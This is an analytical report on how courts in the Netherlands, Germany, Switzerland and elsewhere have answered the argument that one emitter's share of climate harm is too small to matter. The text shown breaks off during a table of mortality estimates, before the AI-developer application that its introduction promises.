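# The drop-in-the-ocean defence in climate litigation and what its rejection means for AI developers

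## The defence, its four versions and the cases that met it

The drop-in-the-ocean defence is a family of arguments that governments and companies make when sued over climate change. The defendant usually accepts that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but it says it need not cut its own emissions because the cut would make no real difference. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation*, count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, over three quarters of them from 2015 or later. Only some of these cases raise the defence, but courts on several continents have now had to answer it.

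The same defence can be raised for harms other than climate change. A company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day (a frontier AI developer) may add to a catastrophic risk to which its competitors also add. It can then argue that holding back would change nothing because its competitors would continue. Whether the judges' responses to polluters also apply to the developer depends on which version of the argument it makes, and the versions are easy to confuse.

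### The argument and its versions

Put as premises and a conclusion, the defence runs:

1. A court should make a defendant cut its emissions, or pay for the harm they do, only if those emissions make a real difference to the harm.
2. The defendant's emissions make no real difference to the harm.
3. Therefore a court should not make the defendant cut or pay.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. A judge can reject premise 1 by finding that a duty binds whether or not performing it changes the outcome, or reject premise 2 by finding that the emissions do make a difference. The defence has four versions because a defendant can support premise 2 with any of four separate claims.

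The small-share argument is that the defendant's emissions are too small a part of the world total for a cut to matter. The Dutch State made this argument and lost in a case brought by Urgenda, a citizens' platform. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) held that a country cannot escape its responsibility by arguing that its emissions are relatively limited and that reducing them would have very little effect worldwide.

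In the inaction argument, the defendant says that cutting its emissions is pointless while other emitters carry on as before and cause the harm on their own. The argument does not depend on the defendant's share of emissions, so even a country responsible for a third of world emissions could make it.

The substitution argument also concerns other emitters, but here they respond to what the defendant does. Shell told the Dutch courts that if a judge ordered it to sell less fossil fuel, another supplier would sell the fuel instead, according to *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a supplier withholds fuel that would have released Q tonnes of CO2, and other suppliers replace a fraction r of it, the replacement rate. World emissions then fall by Q × (1 − r). If others merely fail to cut their own emissions, r is zero and world emissions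 fall by Q. If they replace all the fuel, r is one and world emissions do not fall. A defendant that pleads inaction therefore concedes that its cut would reduce world emissions but calls the reduction insufficient, whereas one that pleads full substitution denies that world emissions would fall at all.

In the causation argument, the defendant says that nobody can trace a victim's particular harm, such as one flood or one lost harvest, to its emissions.

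An invented company shows that these four claims are independent. Suppose the world emits 50 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and a company called Calder emits 50 million of them, or a thousandth. Every other emitter is cutting on schedule, no rival can take over Calder's customers, and scientists can trace a thousandth of a glacier's melting to Calder's emissions. Calder's small-share argument is then true, but the other three are false.

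If Calder instead emits 10 billion tonnes, a fifth of the world total, and the other emitters abandon their planned cuts but don't increase their emissions, only the inaction argument is true. If the others make their planned cuts, but Calder's emissions come from oil that its customers could just as easily buy from rivals with idle wells, only the substitution argument is true, because the rivals would sell whatever Calder withheld. If the rivals have no idle wells and the claimant complains of one storm that no study can link to warming, only the causation argument is true, even though Calder could lower the world total by as much as a fifth.

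A judge who explains why a thousandth of global emissions matters has not yet answered the argument about idle wells. Defendants know this and tend to plead several versions of the defence together.

### The climate and legal terms

The carbon budget is the total CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a stated limit. The Dutch courts found, and the State did not dispute, that warming rises linearly with human emissions, so a limit on warming implies a limit on the tonnes emitted. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands worked with concentrations of greenhouse gases in the air. Scientists thought a concentration of 450 parts per million in 2100 was compatible with 2°C of warming, and 430 with 1.5°C. The air already held 401 parts per million, which left very little room.

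Those two temperatures come up constantly because of the Paris Agreement, the December 2015 treaty in which nearly 200 nations undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each party sets its own national target and submits a new one every five years. The treaty binds only states, as companies point out in their defence, but judges use it as a guide to what national law requires of companies.

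In the Shell case, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) divided a company's emissions into the three categories of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a worldwide accounting standard. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from installations that the company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam or heat that it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those its customers release when they use its products. Customers' use of the products typically accounts for 80–90% of a fossil fuel company's total emissions (Setzer and Merner, 2026). The substitution argument also applies most naturally to Scope 3, since customers can change suppliers.

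Most of the Dutch cases rest on two legal sources, and Urgenda relied on both, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*. One is article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, which makes a person liable for breaking a statute and also for violating what the code calls proper social conduct, a standard lawyers call the unwritten duty of care. No statute spells out this standard, so judges have to draw its content from other sources. The claimants against Shell proposed using earlier Dutch rulings on endangerment, the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, the science behind that goal and the European Convention on Human Rights, according to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The appeal court agreed that the standard applies to companies. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) reports that the court held that all companies must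 do their part to limit warming to 1.5°C, especially those whose products have contributed to the problem.

The other source is the European Convention, which protects the right to life in Article 2 and the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8. Both articles require a state that knows of a real and immediate risk to people's lives or welfare to take suitable measures against it, unless the burden would be impossible or disproportionate. This applies even if the danger threatens a whole population and is far off. Because these duties fall on states, the two articles can affect a suit against a company only indirectly, by helping to define the unwritten duty of care.

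The remedy sought matters as much as the legal source of the claim. An order to reduce emissions concerns those the defendant has yet to release. The claimant must show a duty and a risk, and the judge may well ask whether the order would achieve anything, which allows the defendant to argue substitution. A claim for damages, or for a contribution to protective works, concerns harm or danger to a particular person, who must connect it to the defendant's past emissions, so the causation argument is stronger there. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, asked the German energy company RWE for about US$20,000 towards protecting his town from a glacial flood, because RWE had produced 0.38% of the emissions (which implies works costing a little over $5 million). He needed that percentage to calculate his claim. The order against the Netherlands was for a 25% cut from the country's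 own 1990 emissions, which a judge can set without knowing its share of the world total. Some claimants ask for both remedies. In their case against the Swiss cement maker Holcim, four Indonesian islanders seek compensation and emissions cuts of 43% by 2030 and 69% by 2040, from 2019 levels.

### The main cases

The table compares the best-known rulings. A dash means that the argument does not depend on the size of the defendant's share.

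| Defendant (case) | Court and date | Share of world emissions | What the defendant argued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil and others (Kivalina) | US District Court, Northern District of California, 2009 | – | That the question belonged to politics, which is none of the four versions | Claim dismissed, partly on this ground |
| The Netherlands (Urgenda) | Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 20 December 2019 | About 0.4% | Small share | Defence failed; the order to cut 25% by the end of 2020 became final |
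| Germany (Neubauer) | Federal Constitutional Court, April 2021 | – | Inaction of others | Defence failed; parts of the country's climate policy breached fundamental rights |
| Shell (Milieudefensie) | The Hague Court of Appeal, 12 November 2024 | Depends on whether customers' emissions count | Small share; substitution | Small share failed, substitution succeeded for scope 3; the court lifted the order to cut 45% |
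| RWE (Lliuya) | Higher Regional Court of Hamm, May 2025 | 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gases | Small share; causation | Liability possible in principle; claim dismissed because the flood risk to the claimant was too low |
| Holcim (Asmania) | Cantonal Court of Zug, 17 December 2025 | – | Substitution | Defence failed; case may proceed, but Holcim has appealed |

The governments in the table lost. In Germany, young claimants had challenged a target of cutting emissions by 55% by 2030, Energy Monitor reported. Soon after the ruling, the government raised that target and brought the date for carbon neutrality forward to 2045, according to *Litigating the Climate Emergency*. In Belgium, the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered the federal state and two of its regions to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030.

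Famous victories aren't representative, though. Setzer and Higham looked at every case they could find in which a country's highest court ruled on a challenge to the government's overall climate policy. Of 49, they class 18 as good for climate action and 31 as bad. These figures don't show how often the drop-in-the-ocean defence was the reason a case failed. In North America, for instance, they attribute the low success rate to strict rules on who may sue and a conservative approach to climate claims.

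Companies have done better still. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed identical claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz that sought to ban sales of new combustion-engine cars after 2030 and cap the emissions of those sold before then. When Setzer and Higham published in June 2026, no court order still in force required a company to change its conduct or pay damages over its contribution to climate change as a whole or its general climate policy. On 25 June the Paris Judicial Court came closer when it required the oil company TotalEnergies to address its customers' emissions in the risk plan that French law requires from large companies. The court declined to ban new fossil fuel projects or impose production cuts.

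Two accounts of the Shell appeal ruling disagree. Setzer and Merner write that the court found both the market substitution and the drop-in-the-ocean arguments persuasive. Walker-Crawford and colleagues write that only substitution persuaded the court, and that it rejected the idea that Shell's contribution was legally irrelevant in a global problem. The judgment supports the second account. In its opening summary, the court says that Shell has an obligation to counter dangerous climate change, though the court could not set that obligation at 45% or any other percentage. A court that thought Shell's share too small to matter would hardly have found such an obligation. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands heard the case in May 2026, and Setzer and Merner expect a ruling in early 2027.

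### How the London School of Economics guide sorts corporate defences

The guide by Walker-Crawford and colleagues, which two research institutes at the London School of Economics and Imperial College London published in April 2026, is the most systematic attempt to classify what companies say in reply to such claims. Its authors read the pleadings and judgments in ten cases from eight countries, logged each argument and grouped the recurring ones into six strategies:

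| Strategy | Cases given as examples | How courts have responded |
|---|---|---|
| Diffused responsibility: climate change is everyone's doing | 6 | Rejected in the RWE, Holcim and Shell rulings |
| Absence of legal duty | 3 | Courts accept that a duty can exist in principle |
| Scientific uncertainty | 4 | Mixed; it helped Shell escape a fixed percentage |
| Market substitution | 3 | Split: accepted for Shell's scope 3, rejected for Holcim |
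| Scientific credibility: the experts are partial | 2 | Handled by procedure, such as neutral experts |
| Judicial competence: the matter belongs to politics | 3 | Increasingly rejected, though it succeeded in Kivalina |

In the authors' view, companies have had limited success arguing that climate change is a diffuse social problem that judges cannot address. Arguments based on scientific uncertainty and market substitution have worked better.

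The six strategies do not match the four versions of the defence exactly. In the study, "drop in the ocean" is closely related to diffused responsibility and means what this report calls the small-share argument. Substitution has its own class. The causation argument is split between diffused responsibility and scientific uncertainty, where the Italian energy company Eni, for example, contends that the science of attributing harm to particular emitters is too young to rely on. The inaction argument has no class, which is unsurprising in a study of companies. A government can point to other governments that have broken their promises, but a company in a competitive market has a stronger argument, that its rivals would take the business.

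The guide's conclusions about each strategy rest on few decisions. The authors chose ten cases in which claimants wanted to set a precedent and climate science figured heavily, and most have not reached a final judgment. The findings on diffused responsibility come from three rulings, of which Holcim's is preliminary and Shell's is before a higher court. Walker-Crawford also took part in the RWE case as an independent researcher, which the guide discloses. Even so, the three courts applied the law of three countries and reached the same conclusion about small shares of emissions. There are only two rulings on substitution to compare, and they reach opposite conclusions.

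## A defendant answers for its own share even when others do not act

Partial responsibility, the principle that each contributor to a joint harm answers for its own part, entered climate law mainly through Urgenda's suit against the Dutch State. Between 2015 and 2019, three courts sided with Urgenda on the 25% emissions cut and rejected the arguments that the Dutch share was small and that other countries were not acting. But the courts gave different reasons, and some depend on facts about the Netherlands or on human rights law that would not apply to every defendant.

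### The first two Urgenda rulings

The State did not dispute the danger or that it had to help reduce emissions, but it argued that the law did not require a 25% cut by the end of 2020. Its own policy would deliver about 17%. It told the Hague District Court (2015) that the Netherlands produced 0.5% of world emissions, and that the stricter target would cut greenhouse gas emissions by a further 23.75 to 49.32 million tonnes by 2020, or 0.04–0.09% of the world total (paragraph 4.78). It said that whether warming stayed below 2°C would depend mainly on the big emitters, so Urgenda had nothing to gain from the order it sought.

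The court concluded instead that every country had to do more, the Netherlands included, because existing pledges would leave a gap of 14 to 17 billion tonnes by 2030 between actual emissions and those compatible with the temperature goal (4.79). It also relied on the Dutch Supreme Court's 1988 Potash Mines ruling, which concerned French mines whose waste salt reached Dutch growers through the Rhine. The District Court took from that case the rule that a polluter cannot escape liability by calling its contribution minor, and applied it by analogy to a danger that the State could still help to avert. It added that the Netherlands had agreed with other industrialised countries to take the lead in cutting emissions, and that Dutch emissions per head were among the highest in the world.

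Those two facts make the ruling a weaker precedent for small shares in general. A poor, populous country could produce the same 0.5% of world emissions but emit very little per head, and could fairly argue that half of the court's reasoning did not apply to it.

The State also made a form of the substitution argument, that other European countries would emit whatever the Netherlands saved. The court cited research reported by the UN's climate science panel, which found that increases elsewhere offset 12% of a cut on average, and noted that the European Commission had so far seen no sign of any such effect (4.81). At that rate, the extra Dutch cut would still lower world emissions by roughly 21 to 43 million tonnes. But the 12% was an average across studies and did not show what would happen under the EU's own cap on emissions, which became the State's main point on appeal.

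The Hague Court of Appeal upheld the order on 9 October 2018, but on a different legal ground. The District Court had relied on the unwritten duty of care because it thought that Urgenda, as an organisation, could not invoke the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal held that Urgenda could invoke Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention on behalf of Dutch residents. The state argued that the Netherlands could not solve a global problem alone. The court agreed, but held that this did not release the state from taking the measures within its own territory and capabilities that, together with other states' efforts, would protect people (paragraphs 61 and 62).

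The EU caps the total emissions of its power stations and heavy industry, and companies trade allowances within that cap. The State argued that if Dutch plants emitted less, they would need fewer allowances, and plants elsewhere could buy the spare ones and emit more, leaving the total at the cap. If the argument is right, the replacement rate for these emissions is one.

The court gave two answers (56). The first was that other member states had their own responsibility to cut emissions, and that nobody could assume they would do less than the Netherlands, since Germany, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Sweden and France were all well ahead of it. This answer is weak by itself, because companies trade the allowances, and a government's responsibility does not stop a power station from buying a spare one. The second answer was stronger. Urgenda had filed reports, including one by the Danish Council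 on Climate Change, which concluded that the surplus of allowances was so large that no waterbed effect could occur before 2050, and the State had given no reasons to doubt them.

The related argument about carbon leakage, that companies would move production to countries with laxer rules, failed because the State gave no evidence that they would (57). The judges also noted that the government had meanwhile set itself a 49% cut by 2030, well above the EU's 40%, so it evidently did not find these arguments decisive itself (58). Both arguments therefore failed mostly for lack of evidence. Paragraphs 55 to 58 do not rule out a win for a defendant with good evidence of substitution, and Shell later won part of its appeal on that argument.

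The court gives its most general reason in paragraph 64, which is that accepting the State's plea would let any state sued over climate change argue that it need not act while others do not. Urgenda could not avoid this problem by suing all the states together, because it had no way to bring them all before a Dutch court. People threatened by a global harm would then have no effective remedy against any state, even though they had a right against each one.

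### The Supreme Court's reasons in paragraphs 5.7.1 to 5.8

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands framed the question in a way that helped Urgenda, because the State had to explain why a duty that would otherwise exist should not apply. The court reasoned that if climate change were only a Dutch problem, the State would plainly have to act under Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention (5.6.2). It then asked whether the worldwide origin of the emissions removed that duty (5.6.3).

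The court had also held that a state need not guarantee that the measures it takes under the two articles succeed (5.3.4). A government that does its part has therefore broken no obligation if the danger still arrives. This removes much of the force of the inaction argument, but not all of it. A measure must still be suitable, and a defendant could argue that a cut with no chance of helping anyone is not suitable.

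The court answered in 5.7.1 that the Netherlands must do "its part" even though the problem is global. It began its reasoning with the 1992 United Nations climate convention, whose premise is that every country emits greenhouse gases and suffers the effects, so all must take measures in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities" and their capabilities (5.7.2). The court concluded from the convention's articles on precaution and national policy that each state must take the measures that fit its own responsibilities and means (5.7.3). The convention's parties had repeated this understanding at their annual conferences and in the Paris Agreement (5.7.4).

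The court then turned to the no-harm principle (5.7.5), which, unlike the argument so far, does not depend on what governments had promised one another. Under this general principle of international law, countries must not cause each other harm. Applied to greenhouse gases, it lets others call on a country to contribute to reducing emissions. The country is responsible only for that contribution, which is why the court speaks of partial responsibility.

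To decide how to treat a harm caused by several parties, the court used the rules on state responsibility drawn up by the UN's International Law Commission (5.7.6). Article 47 covers several states that are responsible for the same wrongful act. In their commentary, the drafters contrast this with several states polluting a river through separate discharges. None of those states takes part in another's conduct, so the law judges each by its own conduct and obligations. The same reasoning applies to emissions. The court added that many countries have similar rules in their liability law, and that partial fault still justifies partial responsibility, although the climate convention also takes account of a country's capacity to cut emissions.

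The river example shows how to divide responsibility among states that have each broken an obligation, but it cannot show that a state which discharges a little has broken one. For that the court needed the no-harm principle and the climate convention, and neither gives a citizens' group a right to sue. In 2015 the District Court had refused to derive from either any obligation that the State owed to Urgenda. The Supreme Court instead used them to interpret the European Convention. The European Court of Human Rights reads that convention in harmony with other international law and looks for common ground among states (5.4.2), so what governments have accepted among themselves can help to determine what a resident may demand under Articles 2 and 8. A court applying ordinary liability law would need another way to make that connection.

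In paragraph 5.7.7 the court rejected the inaction and small-share arguments together, "partly in view of the serious consequences" of dangerous climate change. If it accepted them, a country could easily evade its part by pointing to other countries or to the smallness of its own share. In a world of 200 countries with equal emissions, each would have the 0.5% share that the Netherlands claimed, and the small-share argument would excuse them all, even from a duty that the State admitted it had in some form. The court added that if the defence is ruled out, people can hold each country to account for its share, and the chance that all countries will contribute is greatest. The first claim, about the legal consequences of accepting the defence, can be checked by logic alone. The claim that ruling it out gives the best chance of all countries contributing is a forecast of how governments will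 behave.

The Supreme Court added that every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget, so none is negligible (5.7.8). It also reasoned that because climate change threatens human rights, people must be able to invoke those rights against individual states, as the right to an effective remedy in Article 13 of the European Convention requires (5.7.9). This gave the Court of Appeal's practical worry about remedies a basis in the treaty's text. In 5.8 the Supreme Court concluded that Articles 2 and 8 oblige states to do their part.

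*A New Classic in Climate Change Litigation*, a comment published by the University of Amsterdam, finds the judgment significant because a court determined one state's responsibility although many others share in causing the harm. That is right about the inaction argument, but the substitution argument is a separate question. The *Advisory opinion on Cassation* (2019), written for the Supreme Court before it ruled, discusses individual responsibility from paragraph 4.187 and the effects of extra Dutch cuts, including leakage and the waterbed, only from 4.199. Paragraphs 5.7.1 to 5.8 of the judgment concern individual responsibility and do not answer a defendant who proves full substitution.

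### Neubauer and the duty not to discourage others

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the same argument in Neubauer, under the German constitution instead of the European Convention. Article 20a of the Basic Law requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility towards future generations. The complainants, who included residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which set the target of cutting emissions by 55% from 1990 levels, did too little.

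Most of their complaints failed. In its order of 24 March 2021 the court let the 2030 target stand, though it appeared to have doubts. The Act allowed emissions of about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases up to 2030, including more than 6 billion tonnes of CO2. An official advisory council had estimated Germany's remaining carbon budget at 6.7 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. On that estimate, less than 1 billion tonnes would remain after 2030 (paragraphs 231 to 233). But the estimate could be wrong in either direction, and the judges would not treat it as an exact legal limit (paragraphs 236 and 237).

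The court found the law unconstitutional in that it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030. If one generation uses up most of the carbon budget, the next faces drastic restrictions on almost everything it does, and the legislator had not prepared for this in time. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to fill the gap. The order did not require a higher 2030 target, but parliament responded by adopting one, a cut of at least 65% that has been in force since 31 August 2021, according to University College Cork's *Neubauer et al v Germany*.

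The inaction argument matters to this result, although the result concerns fairness between generations. The young complainants could object to future restrictions only if the constitution would impose them. If Germany had been free to stop cutting emissions whenever other states did, nobody could have said that a harsh transition lay ahead, and there would have been no burden to spread more fairly. The court therefore needed a duty that held whatever other countries did, which it set out in paragraphs 197 to 204.

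The court started from the fact, which defendants themselves rely on, that no state can stop global warming alone (199). Article 20a therefore obliges Germany to pursue a goal that it can reach only with other states (200). From this the court derived a duty to seek international solutions and a duty to cut emissions at home even if no agreement is reached (201). Germany produced only 2% of world CO2 emissions, but its measures could help stop warming as part of a global effort (202). The state also could not excuse itself by pointing to emissions in other countries, and the court cited earlier rulings to this effect from the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United States and Germany (203).

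Then came an argument that the Dutch courts had only touched on. It goes in steps:

1. The constitution obliges Germany to pursue a goal that it can reach only if other states cooperate.
2. Other states will cooperate only if they trust that the rest, Germany among them, will do the same.
3. If Germany holds back, it gives them a reason to hold back too.
4. Germany would therefore work against its own constitutional goal by holding back, and must avoid doing so.

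The court treated a defendant's need for others to act as a reason to act without waiting for them, although defendants cite the same need to justify waiting. The Paris Agreement made this especially clear, because each party sets its own target and the treaty works only if the parties can see that the others are making an effort (204).

A hypothetical group of five equal emitters shows how much can depend on step 2. Country A will cut in any case, B will cut if at least one other country does, C if two do, D if three do and E if four do, so all five cut. If A instead decides that its fifth of the total is too small to matter and does not cut, none of the others will cut either, so A's decision prevents five cuts rather than one. But if B would cut only after two others had, A's cut would not lead any other country to cut. The reciprocity argument would then give A no reason to go ahead,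 and only the other grounds for the duty would remain.

The order also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on trust. Warming stops only when emissions are climate-neutral everywhere, so Germany's must be too (174). Because the total must reach zero, even small contributors have to be included. This argument does not determine how fast each must cut its emissions or guarantee success if others refuse, but it does answer a government that thinks it could keep emitting its 2%.

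Paragraph 174 comes from the part on the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, who lost. The court found it conceivable that Germany owed them a duty because its emissions caused a small part of the harm they faced (175). It left that question open and said that any such duty would differ in content from the one owed to people in Germany (176). Germany's responsibility for its own share was enough to bind it at home, but the court did not decide whether people harmed abroad can enforce that responsibility.

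### The Bonaire judgment

The Hague District Court returned to the subject on 28 January 2026, in a suit by Greenpeace Netherlands and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It held that the State had violated fundamental rights, in part because Dutch policy lacked absolute targets for cutting emissions, according to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026). The court ordered the State to write absolute targets for the whole economy into national law, with interim targets up to 2050, and to draw up and carry out an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire by 2030, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026). An absolute target limits a country's total emissions, not its emissions per unit of output. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, developed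 countries should take the lead by adopting such targets.

The court did not say in figures how large the Dutch share should be, but it had new guidance on how to assess it. Cannon's *Dutch court draws on ICJ advisory opinion to rule the Dutch government* reports that the judges relied on the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations and on an advisory opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. According to the claimants' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Hague District Court orders the State of the Netherlands to adopt*, the International Court's position is that a state's climate plans must show maximum ambition, taking into account its historical emissions and its prosperity. Neither factor changes if another state misses its target. This is the winning side's reading, and lawyers for the State would presumably put it more narrowly.

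*The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), an independent commentary on Verfassungsblog, contrasts the court's potentially far-reaching remarks on the effort required of states like the Netherlands with a procedural remedy that leaves room for dialogue. The courts in Urgenda ordered a percentage cut in emissions, whereas the Bonaire judgment requires the State to set the numbers itself. The judgment therefore confirms that the State has a share to deliver but does not test how much a court would demand.

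The drop-in-the-ocean defence does not apply to the part of the ruling on adaptation. The court found that the government had discriminated against the people of Bonaire by failing to take sufficient and timely adaptation measures for them, as Verfassungsblog also reports. A sea wall protects an island however much other countries emit, so a state cannot excuse failing to build one by pointing to its small share of emissions or to what others do. However, the judgment comes from a court of first instance. The State contested the first Urgenda judgment for four and a half years through two higher courts, and the reasoning people now rely on comes from the last of them.

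### Whether a share presupposes an agreed scheme

Words such as "share" and "part" suggest a joint undertaking with a division of labour. If people agree to clear a footpath together, each owes some hours of work, but a neighbour who never joined owes none, and even a member might reasonably go home if nobody else turns up. A critic can say that the courts applied this language to a scheme whose terms do not bind anyone. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted that the reduction agreements made at climate conferences are not legally binding (6.2), and it based three paragraphs of its judgment on a treaty that it read as a promise by all parties to act.

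The courts reply that the duty does not come only from the scheme. Both the no-harm principle and the river example concern what a state does to others, and people downstream can complain even if the polluters have no contract with one another. A country that emits adds to the danger, whereas the absent neighbour in the footpath case merely fails to help. The Dutch Supreme Court concluded explicitly that the Netherlands must reduce its emissions even without any international agreement, binding or not (6.3). The German Constitutional Court said the same (paragraph 201) and added that a state cannot escape a specific obligation to cut emissions by arguing that its share is impossible to determine (paragraph 225).

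The critic still has a point about amounts. Without an accepted way of dividing the effort, a judge can see that a country which does nothing has fallen short, but has trouble saying by how much. The Supreme Court acknowledged this when it called the division of the effort, in principle, a matter for politics. A court can establish a state's minimum fair share only where there is clear international consensus (6.3), and the 25% figure came from such a consensus. An agreed scheme, or something close to it, therefore seems necessary for a court to order a specific reduction, but not for the duty to exist.

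International lawyers usually apply the no-harm principle only to significant harm, and one small emitter's contribution may not be significant on its own. A court that relies on the principle then needs a further reason to count small contributions. The German argument from trust also has a limit, because it depends on a scheme, or at least the prospect of one. Countries can reassure each other only if they have a common goal against which to judge one another's efforts. The court supplied this link by obliging Germany to seek international agreements as well as cut its own emissions. Where contributors to a harm have no common goal and cannot observe each other, the no-harm argument still applies but the argument from trust is weak.

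### Whether other states follow

The other objection is to the forecast in 5.7.7 that all countries are most likely to contribute if courts reject the defence. The Supreme Court supported this forecast by referring to the principles of the climate convention, but cited no evidence about how governments respond to one another's court cases. The opposite could also happen, because a government that sees the Netherlands cut its emissions more may conclude that someone else is dealing with the problem and cut its own a little less.

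One reply is that the judgment would stand without the forecast. Accepting the defence would excuse every state and, as the Court of Appeal pointed out, leave no remedy. Neither point depends on what any foreign government does next. The German version is also more modest than the Dutch one. The Constitutional Court said that Germany must avoid giving other states a reason not to follow it, without predicting that they would. That argument requires only that some of them might use the excuse.

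The Urgenda record contains some evidence that governments might adjust their effort to what others do, as step 2 of the German argument assumes. In 2010 the EU offered to raise its cut for 2020 from 20% to 30% if, among other conditions, other developed countries made comparable commitments. It did not raise the target, and the Dutch government, which had been aiming at 30%, adjusted downwards to the EU's level after 2011 without giving any scientific reason. The State told the District Court in 2015 that it could meet 30% if the EU's condition were fulfilled (4.70).

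There is much less evidence of the upward kind. In 2018 the Court of Appeal used the better records of Germany, Denmark, Sweden and others against the State, but those records also show that years of stronger effort by its neighbours had not brought the Netherlands up to their level. Judges have followed one another more readily. Neubauer cites all three Urgenda rulings. Against the inaction argument, it also cites a January 2020 ruling by a US federal appeals court, but that court told the lower court to dismiss the claim because the judges thought the remedy lay outside their power. By Setzer and Higham's count, most rulings by countries' highest courts on overall climate policy have gone against climate action.

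The Constitutional Court mentioned another way in which one country's cuts can spread. Binding targets create demand for new technology, and the German market is large enough that this might have a noticeable effect even though Germany is small in world terms (250). The effect does not depend on trust between governments, since a cheaper clean product sells even in countries that have made no climate commitments. The court called the effect conceivable but did not estimate its size. Small countries could rely on it less than Germany can, because their markets create less demand.

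Whether other countries would follow a Dutch cut is hard to settle by measurement. The State's 2015 figures imply world emissions of about 55 billion tonnes a year. If the Dutch cut led other countries to reduce their emissions by 0.1%, that would save about 55 million tonnes, more than the whole extra cut Urgenda sought. If it led them to relax by 0.1%, the increase would cancel the cut entirely. Emissions vary by more than that from year to year for many reasons, so no one could detect either effect in the statistics. A judge is therefore unlikely to be able to establish as fact whether others will follow, and does better to rely on the arguments about evasion and remedy, which do not require such a finding.

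## Why courts say no reduction is negligible

Some of the Dutch judges' reasons for rejecting the small-share argument would stand even if a Dutch cut did nothing for the climate, but the judges also gave a physical reason. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held in paragraph 4.6 that every emission "leads to an increase in the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere", and in 5.7.8 that "no reduction is negligible". The State had argued that the extra cut would have "no measurable effect" on the global rise in temperature. Judging by the numbers, both claims seem to be right, although they appear to conflict.

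### How much warming the disputed tonnes cause

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, found in 2021 that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Because warming depends on this total, a tonne adds about the same amount whichever country emits it.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the parties were arguing over the gap between the EU's 20% target and the 25% that the lower courts had ordered. The Netherlands emitted roughly 220 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990, so five percentage points come to about 11 million tonnes a year:

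11 million ÷ 1,000 billion × 0.45°C ≈ 0.000005°C

Each year of emissions at the laxer target would therefore add about five millionths of a degree, or between three and seven millionths on the IPCC's likely range. This is slightly too high, because the IPCC's figure applies to CO2, which made up 85% of Dutch emissions. The gap was probably also narrower. By 2018 the expected Dutch cut had risen to 23%, largely because a new calculation method had raised the estimate of 1990 emissions. On that forecast the order required a further cut of only two percentage points, which would avoid about two millionths of a degree of warming a year.

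The State's claim was correct, because no instrument could detect such a difference. Global temperature naturally varies by about a tenth of a degree from year to year, 20,000 times as much. In 2020, pandemic restrictions cut world CO2 emissions by roughly 2 billion tonnes, nearly two hundred times the Dutch gap, and the IPCC still found that the climate's response could not be detected above natural variability.

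But the same test would also excuse a failure to make much larger cuts. The IPCC compared steep global emissions cuts with continued high emissions, and concluded that the difference in temperature trends would take around 20 years to become distinguishable from natural variability. If only measurable effects counted, all the world's governments could claim for years that their cuts were achieving nothing.

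*Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein et al., 2026) estimates that the world can emit another 170 billion tonnes of CO2 with an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 1,055 billion for 2°C. People emit about 42.4 billion tonnes a year, which would use up the smaller budget in four years and the larger one in 25. At that rate, the world emits the 11 million tonnes of the Dutch gap in about two and a quarter hours.

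*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) reports that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025 and that warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years. National Sustainability News' *Three years of carbon budget left* reports that the same research puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 130 billion tonnes. The two estimates of the budget differ by 40 billion tonnes, more than 3,000 times the Dutch gap, so nobody could show that the Dutch tonnes in particular would take the world over the limit.

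The Supreme Court didn't need to establish that, because a reduction helps whether or not the world keeps to its carbon budget. If the world overshoots, the planet ends up very slightly cooler than it would have been. If it stays within the budget, the final temperature is the same, but the remaining cuts can be a little smaller or later. The court made the converse point in 4.6, that each postponement makes the later cuts stricter.

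### How many deaths the same tonnes cause

Nobody would notice five millionths of a degree, so it is hard to judge whether it matters. In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Bressler (2021) instead estimated how many more people would die from temperature-related causes between 2020 and 2100 if the world emitted one extra tonne of CO2 in 2020. He used DICE-2016, an established computer model of the economy and the climate, and added a function, based on published studies, that relates temperature to death rates.

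The answer depends on how hot the world becomes. The table applies his figures to the Dutch gap of 11 million tonnes.

| World emissions | Warming by 2100 | Deaths per million tonnes | Deaths from 11 million tonnes | Low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline scenario | 4.1°C | 226 | about 2,500 | −1,900 to 7,500 |
| The model's optimal policy | 2.4°C | 107 | about 1,200 | −2,400 to 5,700 |

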